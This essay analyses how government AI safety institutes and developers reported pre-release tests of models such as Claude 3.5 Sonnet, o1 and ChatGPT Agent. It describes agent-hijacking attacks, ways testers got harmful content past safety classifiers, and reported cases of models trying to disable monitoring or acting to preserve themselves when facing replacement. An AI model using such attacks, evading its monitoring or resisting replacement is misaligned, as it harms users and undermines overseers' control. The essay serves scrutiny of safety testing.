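Near the start of the report, US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to take the results as a sign of whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". The tests covered few areas, the findings were preliminary, and many other factors affect risk. Given this disclaimer, neither Anthropic nor its critics could cite the report as clearance for release or as proof that the company should have held the model back.

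In the safeguards section, UK AISI wrote that upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors from extracting responses to malicious queries". In May, it had made such a judgment only about models it did not name.

The word "determined" makes the judgment milder than the evidence supports. UK AISI reported in the same passage that the model was vulnerable to "basic and previously known attacks". UK AISI needed some skill to write its main attack, but two of the attacks were public ones that it had changed little or not at all. One of these, which a moderately persistent person could have used, worked on 60.7% of questions within five tries.

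The same sentence ends by calling the result "consistent with prior research on the vulnerability of other public AI systems". US AISI attached a nearly identical clause to its own finding. The comparison is accurate, since in May simple attacks had worked on all four models that UK AISI tried. It also makes naming Anthropic less unfair, because readers might otherwise suppose that its rivals had solved the problem. But it presents a finding about one product as a fact about the industry, which leaves no particular company responsible for it.

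US AISI's summary is softer again. It gives percentages for cyber and software but none for safeguards. It says only that the American testers got past the safeguards "in most cases" and that the safeguards in the British tests "can be routinely circumvented". The wording is strong, but a journalist who read only the summary could have put 36% or 57% in a headline, not 97.8%. The summary also refers to "the version of the safeguards" that each institute tested, and adds that companies can use other measures against misuse. That is fair, because a company may also monitor accounts and ban abusers, which the institutes did not test.

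Some of the report's caveats are unfavourable to Anthropic. The institutes predicted that real users would find ways to "more thoroughly bypass" the safeguards than the institutes had in a short test. They also said that, because of their spending limits, their results might understate what the model could do.

At least one outside group, the Center for AI Policy, ignored the hedges. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the advocacy group wrote that in any other industry a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall, and it urged Congress to give US AISI formal authority. The group was right that the safeguards had failed the tests, but its recall comparison is weaker because a recall needs an agreed standard, and there was none for chatbots. It also combined the safeguard and biology results to describe a model with "dangerous capabilities", although US AISI had not tested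 for help with weapons.

### Why the wording is so cautious

Pressure from Anthropic is one possible cause. The company saw findings early, the terms of its agreement with US AISI are secret, and the institutes depended on it for access to its next model. A company's communications staff would have asked for the clause about other AI systems and for leaving safeguard percentages out of the summary.

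But a company able to soften the report would surely have started with the safeguard section, where the institutes printed the compliance rates in full, with the company's name attached. They also kept the sentence about determined actors, so if Anthropic asked for changes, it did not get the most important ones. The relationship continued after the report. Anthropic's later account of the work, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, calls the institutes' outside perspective "invaluable" and argues that deeper access makes government testers more effective.

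Standing practice explains most of the disclaimers better than pressure from the company does. UK AISI had put a similar disclaimer on its May results, which named no company. One paragraph of the joint report, which states that naming a commercial product does not imply "recommendation or endorsement", reads like standard agency text. It probably comes from NIST, which often has to mention commercial products, and the institutes extended it to cover the British department. Strictly, the paragraph concerns only products used to perform the tests. It guards against the appearance of praise and would not stop either institute from criticising a product.

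The US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report on OpenAI's o1, published a month later, also has a disclaimer section, with an added part on the limits of the results. NIST's summary has the same sentence about sharing findings with the developer before release. The institutes were probably working from a template, which is a simpler explanation than both companies asking for the same protection.

Scientific caution explains much of the remaining hedging. The institutes had little time, small sets of challenges and new graders, and many of the differences they reported were within the margin of error. These limits are a good reason to hedge the capability results, but they do little to justify hedging the safeguard results, which were among the least ambiguous in the report and included a jump from 12.9% to 84.4%.

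None of this explains why the summary omits the safeguard percentages. The institutes may have feared that readers would misread an attack success rate, wanted to avoid advertising how well the attacks worked, or wanted to spare Anthropic bad publicity. The first two are reasonable motives for a public body, and the third need not have involved a request from the company. On the available evidence, the disclaimers were mostly habit, but the institutes chose to publish a thin summary and have not explained why.

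### The agent-hijacking post of January 2025

US AISI wrote about the same model again on 17 January 2025, 87 days after the model's release. The post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, is now credited to CAISI, the institute's new name, because the institute updated the page in December 2025. NIST's catalogue entry for the accompanying code, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, still credits US AISI.

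The November report did not cover agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read while it works for its user, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions. The user is the victim of a hijacking, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get past the safeguards.

US AISI started from AgentDojo, a public test by researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing a malicious one, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task. US AISI added malicious tasks of its own in three areas: running a hostile program on the user's computer, sending out user data in bulk, and emailing personalised phishing messages to people the user was due to meet. US AISI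 "frequently" got the agent to comply in all three.

The upgraded Sonnet was one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks, and it did clearly better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. US AISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with UK AISI to develop attacks specifically for this model. The testers developed the attacks on one group of user tasks in the workspace setting and measured the results on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the testers had not designed them for.

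The rise from 11% to 81% shows how much testing with an old set of attacks can overstate a new model's security, particularly if the developer has had time to train against attacks of that kind. It does not mean that the model had become less secure. It also doesn't show that the upgraded Sonnet was less secure than its rivals, because US AISI did not report building special attacks for any other model.

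A second pair of figures, easily confused with the first, gives the average success rate across five malicious tasks tested by US AISI. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25 attempts. Some tasks succeeded far more often than others. According to the post, running a malicious script was both easy to achieve and serious in its consequences, while data theft succeeded less often but would do great harm.

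Unlike the November report, this post presents the work as four lessons for people who design tests, such as the need to adapt attacks to each new model. CAISI leaves Anthropic's name out of the title and does not judge its safeguards, as UK AISI had. But CAISI does name the model in the text, and the 81% figure is as damaging as any in the November report. A reader looking for criticism of Anthropic could easily pass over the post because it looks like advice on method.

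Anthropic had claimed in its system card that the upgraded model was better at recognising and resisting such attacks, while advising customers to take extra precautions when letting it operate a computer. The American results support the claim for known attacks and show how far it falls short for new ones. The post includes no reply from Anthropic and, unlike the November report, no statement that the company saw the findings before publication. Anthropic may have seen them, or replied elsewhere.

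## The joint US–UK report on OpenAI o1, December 2024

US AISI and UK AISI published their second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. Their report on Sonnet had come 28 days after that model's release. NIST and UK AISI both give 18 December as the publication date of the o1 summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem in a long written "chain of thought" before it answers. The institutes had already compared its predecessor, o1-preview, with Sonnet. They shared initial findings with OpenAI before the release, as they had with Anthropic. The new report is shorter, at 34 numbered pages, and covers three areas instead of four, leaving out safeguards.

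### The results

The institutes reported that o1 performed largely "on par with" o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except that it was more capable in cryptography challenges.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges, solved within ten tries | US AISI | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, "technical non-expert" level, within ten tries | UK AISI | 79% | 90% |
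| Cyber, "apprentice" level, within ten tries | UK AISI | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, average score | US AISI | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering, first try | UK AISI | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning, first try | UK AISI | 57% | 58% |

In the American cyber test, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that had taken the fastest human team between 36 and 65 minutes. It solved one of these three in all ten tries, another in three and the last in one. As the number of permitted steps rose towards the limit of 100, o1 kept solving more challenges after the other models had levelled off, so a higher limit might have widened its lead.

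US AISI also had specialists from its own staff, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read transcripts of the models' attempts. They gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses implied for real attacks. The institutes published none of these opinions, though readers would probably have learned more about the danger from them than from the percentages.

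The British cyber results were less favorable to o1, and the institutes reported one of them inconsistently. Their opening summary gave 46% for both o1 and the best comparison model at apprentice level. The detailed results and NIST's web summary both gave 36% for o1 and 46% for the comparison model, so the opening summary's figure for o1 is probably a mistake. Even 36% is odd, because the institutes counted 13 apprentice challenges, and solving five of them would give 38%. Either way, the gap was one or two challenges, and UK AISI described o1's results as within the margin of error of the best existing models.

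One of the report's more worrying passages describes a UK AISI finding from an extra test of o1-preview, not o1. In that test, o1-preview could warn a user when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise on how to avoid them. UK AISI predicted that o1 could probably do the same because it scored better on the automated networking tasks.

US AISI's biology test used the same five sets of public questions as before. o1 scored below human experts on four sets and roughly level with them on questions about tables in research papers. With software tools, o1 came close to the experts on DNA and protein sequences, where the upgraded Sonnet had outscored them. On 33 questions about cloning DNA, o1 matched the experts when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

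To check the effect of the question format, US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that multiple choice had inflated them. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for 379, so the stricter format may have been a little unfair. US AISI concluded that the implications for real-world risk were still uncertain.

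In the American software tests, o1 had a large lead on one machine-learning task that its average does not show. The task required making a language model run faster, and o1 scored 41% against 14% for the next best model, although the uncertainty around o1's figure was wide. (US AISI said it ran nine machine-learning tasks, but its table lists eight, and the published average covers only those eight.) In the British tests, o1 led on all three levels of GAIA, a public set of questions for AI assistants, but trailed on software engineering. It scored 2% on the British machine-learning tasks, the same as the upgraded Sonnet.

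Small gaps between models' scores deserve little weight, because the upgraded Sonnet's own scores changed between the two reports. Its score on the American cyber challenges rose from 32.5% to 35%, its apprentice-level score rose from 36% to 46%, and its machine-learning average fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes tested a pre-release Sonnet in November and the public one in December, and they may also have changed their test software or task sets. Whatever the cause, some of these shifts are about as large as o1's ten-point lead in the American cyber test.

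### Which version of o1 the institutes tested

The institutes gave a much stronger reason for caution in a new section on the limits of the results. They had tested an early version of o1 that often failed to call software tools correctly or format its output properly. They rewrote prompts, added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and reran the full set of tests. Some faults evidently remained, since they warned that a version "better optimized for tool use" might do better on many tests. They made "no claims" about any other version.

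One British result shows how much the early o1's trouble with tools could have lowered its scores. Bugged Tools is a group of 1,000 short tasks in which the model must notice when a software tool has given it a wrong answer. The early o1 succeeded on 24% of first tries, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. UK AISI did not explain the drop, but the trouble with tools is a likelier cause than a real loss of ability that large, because o1 beat o1-preview at answering difficult assistant questions. If o1 had matched o1-preview on Bugged Tools, its average over all 14 groups of short tasks would have been 59% instead of 55%, compared with 60% for o1-preview.

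OpenAI (2024) reported in the o1 system card that METR, another tester, had evaluated an earlier version of the model and judged about 70% of its failures likely to be spurious, including failures to use the tools properly. That version seemed to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with basic test software, but it did better with slightly adapted software that let it choose among six options at each step. METR may not have tested the same version as the institutes, but the same model could evidently rank above or below a rival depending on the test software.

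The institutes' scores are therefore good evidence of o1's minimum capabilities but not of its limits. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the "ceiling of capabilities" in cyber.

The institutes gave Sonnet's technical name but not that of the early o1 version. In one passage they described the o1 version as "released on Dec 5, 2024", which does not fit their statement that it lacked some of the protections planned for the public model. OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) announced a "new post-trained version" of o1, dated 17 December, which could call outside software. The institutes' report came out a day later and did not cover that version, which would have most interested business customers who wanted o1 to work with tools.

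### No safeguard tests and no British biology results

The institutes gave no reason for leaving out safeguards, but they said that the version they tested "did not have the full set of mitigations" that the public version would have. The most plausible explanation, though it is an inference, is that testing unfinished safeguards would not have revealed much about the finished ones. NIST's web summary includes the warning about tool faults but not the one about missing mitigations, so someone who read only the summary would not have had this clue.

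A less innocent possibility is that OpenAI did not want the institutes to publish a number like the one they had reported a month earlier for the upgraded Sonnet, when one attack worked in 77.8% of first tries. No document shows that OpenAI objected. Time may also have run out, because staff had to run the full set of tests twice. After 5 December, however, access was no longer the obstacle. Paying customers could use o1 in ChatGPT, so the institutes could in principle have tried their public attacks on the real product before publishing, though 13 days might not have been enough for a proper test and the report was about pre-release testing.

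The omission matters because OpenAI had made a safety claim that such a test could check, and the joint report neither supports nor challenges it. In the system card, OpenAI called the o1 models its "most robust models to date", citing large improvements on its hardest jailbreak tests. The card also includes weaker results from a public contest that Gray Swan ran, in which 6% of attempts to obtain harmful text from o1 succeeded, against about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed this to o1's longer and more detailed answers once an attack had worked.

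On biology, UK AISI repeated its November sentence about not publishing its findings, and again gave no reason. That it used the same words for two companies suggests a general practice and makes it less likely that either company asked for the omission.

### What OpenAI said about the tests

OpenAI mentioned the institutes in only one sentence of its system card, saying that they had carried out pre-deployment tests on "a version of the o1 model" and that their work was "not included in this report". The card did include a subsection of results from METR and another from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's results included o1 trying to disable what it took to be its own monitoring, so OpenAI was willing to publish unwelcome outside findings. The institutes may have preferred to publish their own findings, or their work may not have been ready.

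The sentence opens with "as part of our continued effort to partner with external experts", the same words Anthropic had used to introduce the institutes in its October addendum on Sonnet. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or the institutes may have suggested the wording to both companies. If they did, it would be a small sign that the institutes and the companies discussed their public statements in advance, but the phrase alone can't establish that.

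OpenAI's own document was more alarming about biology than the joint report, and more informative about weapons risk. OpenAI rated o1 a "medium" risk for chemical and biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but said the model did not enable non-experts to create one. The institutes published only scores on research questions and said it was uncertain what these meant for real-world risk. UK AISI's unpublished results may have shown something different.

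The two documents reported different results on hacking. OpenAI rated the risk "low" and found o1 no better than o1-preview on its own hacking challenges, where o1 solved 13% of the professional-level ones and o1-preview solved 16%. US AISI found o1 clearly ahead on its public set, 45% against 35%. This does not contradict the "low" rating, which concerned real-world attacks, and the challenges and versions differed. Solving three extra cryptography puzzles is also weak evidence of an ability to break into a company's network. A sceptic could still fairly conclude that whether o1 improved on its predecessor depended on which test they trusted.

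OpenAI disclosed that the o1 version used in the tests of dangerous abilities was "near-final" and that the public model's numbers might differ. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that the card's data did not reflect the released model and that o1's scores on those tests were too poor to take seriously. The complaint about disclosure is overstated, but customers still had no complete set of results, from the company or from governments, for the exact product they were using.

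### The two joint reports line by line

The institutes reused much of the Sonnet report's opening text in the o1 report. With small edits, they kept the sentence about sharing initial findings with the developer and the disclaimers on release decisions, updated versions, comparisons between models and commercial products. Some leftover wording confirms that staff worked from the Sonnet text. NIST's summary calls o1 "the upgraded model", which makes sense only for Sonnet, and the o1 report refers to "three" comparison models but lists four.

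This supports the view that the general disclaimers are an institute template. If a company influenced the o1 report, the signs are more likely to be in the passages that changed.

| Passage | Sonnet report | o1 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the tests | Capabilities and safeguards in a "narrow" set of areas | Capabilities in a "specific" set of areas |
| Limits of the results | No separate section | New section on missing mitigations, tool faults and other versions |
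| What real users may discover | Better performance and more thorough ways past the safeguards | Better performance only |
| Later testing | Plans for more extensive tests after release, as agreements allow | No such plans |
| How the models produce output | An explanation that most write a chain of thought before acting | Explanation removed |
| Test procedure | One full run | Two full runs, with repairs in between |

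Two of these changes were made because there were no safeguard tests, and the second run was done because the tools were faulty. Replacing "narrow" with "specific" describes the tests slightly more favorably, but it could just be an editor's preference.

The new section on limits is the change that OpenAI had most reason to want. Its model had just scored below a rival's on software engineering, and it would want readers to know that the testers had a faulty early version. But the institutes also use the section as a safety warning that the released model may be more capable than the scores suggest. METR's experience indicates that such faults were real, and careful testers would have disclosed them unprompted. The institutes wrote that mitigations "will be implemented" in the public version, although that version had been out for 13 days when they published. They probably wrote the passage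 before 5 December and did not update it. OpenAI could have seen it by then, but nothing in the text shows that it did.

The removal of the chain-of-thought explanation is more interesting. OpenAI did not let outside testers see o1's full chain of thought. Apollo had to work from short summaries that it elicited from the model, and ChatGPT users also saw only summaries. The institutes may have deleted the passage, which described how models reason before they act, because it no longer matched what testers could see in o1's output. That is a simpler explanation than OpenAI asking them to delete it.

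The dropped plan for later tests is the hardest to explain. In November, US AISI and UK AISI had said they would test released models more extensively "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies". US AISI's January post on hijacking the upgraded Sonnet looks like a result of that plan. For o1, the two institutes promised only to improve and broaden their methods in future exercises. They might have had less room to test o1 after release, or they might have been shortening the text.

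### The end of the joint series

The o1 report seems to have been the last long joint report on a named model, although neither institute appears to have announced an end to the series. The next posts in the same category on UK AISI's blog, from March to May 2025, cover the institute's research plans and a grant programme.

Joint testing itself continued. Anthropic later wrote that both institutes had tested versions of its jailbreak defences on models such as Claude Opus 4 before release, so in that case the public heard about the work from the developer.

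The institutes had also tried another kind of joint exercise, one unlikely to replace the long reports. In October and November 2024, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute, SG AISI, ran three general benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released. They named the model, but they wanted to learn how to run tests together and did not expect new findings about it.

Politics is the most obvious reason for the series to end. The o1 report came out about a month before President Trump took office. In June 2025 the American institute took on a new remit to defend American technology abroad as well as test it, which is hard to reconcile with publishing long lists of an American product's weaknesses. But this explains only the American side of the partnership. UK AISI could have carried on alone, and in 2026 it did publish its own reports on named American models.

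The work involved is another plausible reason. For each model, the two institutes had to finish testing before a release date, agree on a text and clear it with two governments. The o1 report shows signs of haste, such as the conflicting apprentice scores and the missing machine-learning task. The results may also not have seemed worth the effort. The main finding was that a faulty early version was mostly no better than models already on sale, and OpenAI had moved on to another version by the time the institutes published it.

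A third possibility is that developers preferred to report government findings themselves, in documents published on release day. This would have solved the institutes' timing problem but let the company choose the words. There is no public record of a developer asking for the change.

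## Findings made public by the developers themselves

The public usually learns about a government test of a particular model from the company that made it. The company mentions the test in the model's system card or in a blog post, and the institute either publishes nothing or refers readers to the company's account. Developers did this before the joint US–UK reports began and continued after the reports stopped.

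### The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The earliest example for a named model is probably the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released four months before the upgraded version that both institutes reported on. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* mentions UK AISI's test in one sentence but does not give the results. UK AISI had tested a "near-final model" before release and shared its results with US AISI under a memorandum of understanding. Update notes in the *Claude 3 Model Card* date the addendum to 20 June 2024, a month after UK AISI published its anonymised results.

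Even mentioning the test was unusual then. On launch day, MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called it "a rare move". Anthropic's own safety policy also did not require the company to run its full set of risk tests on this model, because the model's effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) had not increased enough to trigger them.

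Anthropic wrote that, based on its own assessments, the model belonged at level 2 of its safety scale and so did not pose a risk of catastrophic harm. In the next sentence, it added that it had also worked with partners such as UK AISI to "independently assess" the model. Anthropic did not claim that UK AISI agreed with the rating, and UK AISI had a policy of never calling a model safe, but a reader could easily conclude from the two sentences that it agreed.

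A forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that UK AISI had probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and because the company described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as "internal". Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The argument is weak evidence because it relies on Anthropic's silence, but the concern is reasonable, since a tester whose requests are constantly refused may underestimate what a model can do.

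Five months later, the joint report on this model's successor included some UK AISI figures for this model as a comparison. UK AISI may have run those tests long after June, so the figures may not be among the results it shared with US AISI before the launch.

### The vulnerability posts of September 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with CAISI and UK AISI. UK AISI announced the posts, evidently on the same day, in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and directed readers to the companies' websites. CAISI did the same 13 days later in NIST's three-paragraph *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). It credited its research with "concrete security improvements" without describing any, and both institutes left the details to the companies they had tested.

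The most serious findings concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for a user on a computer of its own. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. These could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

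CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. It thought at first that other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, the kind of attack that US AISI had tried on the upgraded Sonnet. The complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

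A working attack on a product already in use is more alarming than most of the results in the joint reports, which came from exercises and simulations. The only public description of the attack's severity is OpenAI's. The company wrote that the flaws could have helped "a sophisticated attacker" and only "under certain circumstances". Both qualifications may be fair, but CAISI neither repeated nor disputed them in its notice.

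OpenAI also did not give the flaws a severity score, which software companies often assign to security flaws on a standard ten-point scale. The omission is not suspicious, because companies often leave out the score when they can fix a flaw on their own servers and customers have nothing to install. It would have been more useful to know how long the released product had been vulnerable and whether anyone else had found the flaws first, but OpenAI did not address either point.

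UK AISI's work with OpenAI was longer and more collaborative. From May 2025, the institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, models with some refusals removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week.

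UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many different harmful requests. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities worth a detailed report, including a set that let harmful material pass into or out of OpenAI's product without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product, improving enforcement of its rules and further training the classifiers that screen conversations.

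OpenAI then summarised what it called "UK AISI's view", which was that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, it wrote, finding a universal attack on the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of warnings. A real attacker would probably have been banned along the way, but OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers.

OpenAI's wording implies, without stating it, that UK AISI could still find universal attacks that got past the full system after months of repairs. An institute writing its own report might well have opened with this less flattering finding. UK AISI might also have worded its favorable opinion more carefully. "Stronger" is a comparison with an earlier version, not an endorsement, but UK AISI did not publish even that judgment in its own notice, which is mostly about the access it received and the value of the partnership.

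Anthropic described attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Government testers found they could get harmful material past early versions by adding annotations, such as a false claim that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in an encoded form, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of attack. Other attacks disguised requests with ciphers or split a harmful phrase into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection and filtering in response.

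The problem in the last example had apparently not been fixed. The testers had built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic wrote that it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

Anthropic openly described the kinds of weakness the institutes found but gave no success rates. It also did not date the findings or say which came from CAISI and which from UK AISI, so readers can't tell whether the US or the British institute found the flaw that made Anthropic redesign its defenses.

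### Government findings inside system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduces UK AISI's own summary of its results as a quotation. Anthropic replaced the name of the test version with a description in square brackets, but British spellings such as "verbalises" suggest that it did not otherwise edit the text. UK AISI had received an early version of the model on 22 September 2025, a week before release, and sent the summary "on fairly short notice", according to Anthropic.

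UK AISI studied how the model behaved when it learned, on its own or from a tester, that another model would replace it. In 16.6% of the scenarios, the model remarked without prompting that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. When UK AISI asked it directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than the earlier models. Sonnet 4 acted to preserve itself 1.9 times as often as the model did, and Opus 4.1 3.3 times as often. UK AISI warned that these results compare models in artificial settings and do not indicate how often such behavior would occur in normal use.

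The two findings may be connected, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better. UK AISI did not draw that connection in its summary. Apollo Research, a private tester whose summary follows in the same card, was more forthright. It found no strategic deception in its tests but said it could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained the result.

UK AISI also disclosed that it had built its tests on an early version of an Anthropic evaluation tool and on scenarios Anthropic had published. This is a sensible way to get results in a week, but outside tests that start from a company's own tools are less likely to reveal what the company has overlooked.

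Anthropic introduced the summaries as "generally consistent with our own understanding of this model". They begin on page 62 of an almost 150-page document, and the first page describes the model as having a "substantially improved safety profile". Anthropic did, however, discuss the model's awareness of tests at length and called it an urgent sign that the company needed more realistic scenarios.

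Few company accounts contain this much from an institute:

| Company account | Institute named | Institute's figures | Whose words | Institute's own publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | UK AISI and US AISI | None | Anthropic's | Apparently none on this test |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Both | None | Anthropic's | Joint report 28 days after release |
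| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Both | None | OpenAI's | Joint report 13 days after release |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, September 2025 post | CAISI and UK AISI | About 50% success for one attack | OpenAI's | Notices without findings |
| Claude's classifiers, September 2025 post | CAISI and UK AISI | None | Anthropic's | Notices without findings |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Several | UK AISI's, reproduced by Anthropic | Apparently none on this test |
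| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | None in the acknowledgment or section titles | None there | Anthropic's | Apparently none |

Five of the seven accounts are Anthropic's, so they reveal more about that company's habits than the industry's. They don't show steady progress towards fuller reporting. Nine months after the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 thanks "a number of external testers" for sharing their results, but the acknowledgment doesn't name them. None of the card's section titles mentions an institute, although Anthropic lists UK AISI and CAISI among its outside evaluators on its page of voluntary commitments.

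One innocent explanation for the lack of a government figure is that Sonnet 5 was less capable than models Anthropic had already released, and the company wrote that it may skip some of its more laborious tests for such models. But Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. UK AISI had measured the same trend in Sonnet 4.5, so a government figure for Sonnet 5 would have been useful.

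A company can also summarise an outside tester's work by saying only that the tester agreed with the company. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic summarised METR's testing as "consistent with" its own judgment that the risk from automated AI research remained low. METR may well have agreed, but readers can't tell from such a short summary whether it had reservations.

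The company also controls the document after publication. Two days after releasing its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic revised it to credit an outside group, CAIS, for its part in a biology test and to correct some mislabelled charts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists these changes at the front, but an institute whose findings appear only in such a card still depends on the company to correct mistakes.

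### METR's publication terms

METR, a private research organisation, has disclosed much more about its terms with developers than the institutes have. Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, opens with a "note on independence", which says that METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". This gave OpenAI a power of approval, which goes further than advance sight or a right of comment.

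METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property but would not judge the conclusions. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". METR (2026) printed an almost identical note and footnote in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

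OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists METR's report on GPT-5 among the work that testers published after the company had checked it for confidentiality and accuracy. METR's Lucas Sato told a reader online that METR had redacted details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given the company on 1 August. He wrote that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

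OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under one excerpt, testers must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research, and must keep confidential anything they produced with a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Because this applies to individual versions of a model, results from an early version, or from one without safeguards, could stay confidential even after the finished product goes on sale. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, except those for trade secrets.

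OpenAI published these excerpts as terms for outside organisations that carry out pre-deployment assessments, and listed its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately, so they do not establish what the institutes agreed to. But the institutes test the same sort of early and unprotected versions, and OpenAI has the same commercial reasons to protect information about them, so their agreements probably address confidentiality in some way.

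Testers also differ in whether they accept payment. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, regardless of the result, and some decline. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR does not accept compensation for this work, although companies provide it with access and free use of their models. METR also labels each evaluation "Partnership", as with GPT-4.5, or "No company involvement", as with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

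In 2026, METR negotiated better terms for a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the companies had a right to approve the public report. Each received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes to improve accuracy or add information.

Each company could also redact its non-public information or leave the study without the public finding out. METR mentioned a redaction in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced its judgments.

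That admission may be the most useful part of METR's disclosures, because a reader could not have learned it from a contract. A tester with full legal freedom to publish can still soften a report to keep a company's goodwill. The institutes need the same goodwill and probably face the same temptation.

No institute appears to have published a comparable note about its own terms. In their joint 2024 reports, US AISI and UK AISI disclosed only that the developers had received initial findings before release. In its September 2025 notice, UK AISI said that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI said in its notice what it had promised in return.

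The institutes may have no arrangement like METR's to disclose, since a government body might refuse to let a company approve its reports. But if they are free to publish what they like, they could say so in one sentence.

### Weighing the developer route

Findings come out faster when the developer publishes them. UK AISI's figures on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were public on release day, a week after it received the model, while both joint reports had come out well after the models' release. The tradeoff was a summary of about a page, which UK AISI itself called preliminary.

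Private reporting also protects users until a flaw is fixed. If CAISI had announced its attack on ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed the flaw, the announcement would have helped criminals more than customers. Private reporting helps most before launch. Ticong (2026) made this point in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, after Anthropic decided not to give UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Later tests can still find problems, but by then the institute has missed the period when the company could change the safeguards before anyone used the model.

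Neither advantage requires the company to write the public account. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker first, wait for a fix and then publish their own description. Many set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the maker has acted. By 25 September OpenAI had fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws and made them public in its post, so CAISI could have added its own view of their severity to its notice without helping an attacker.

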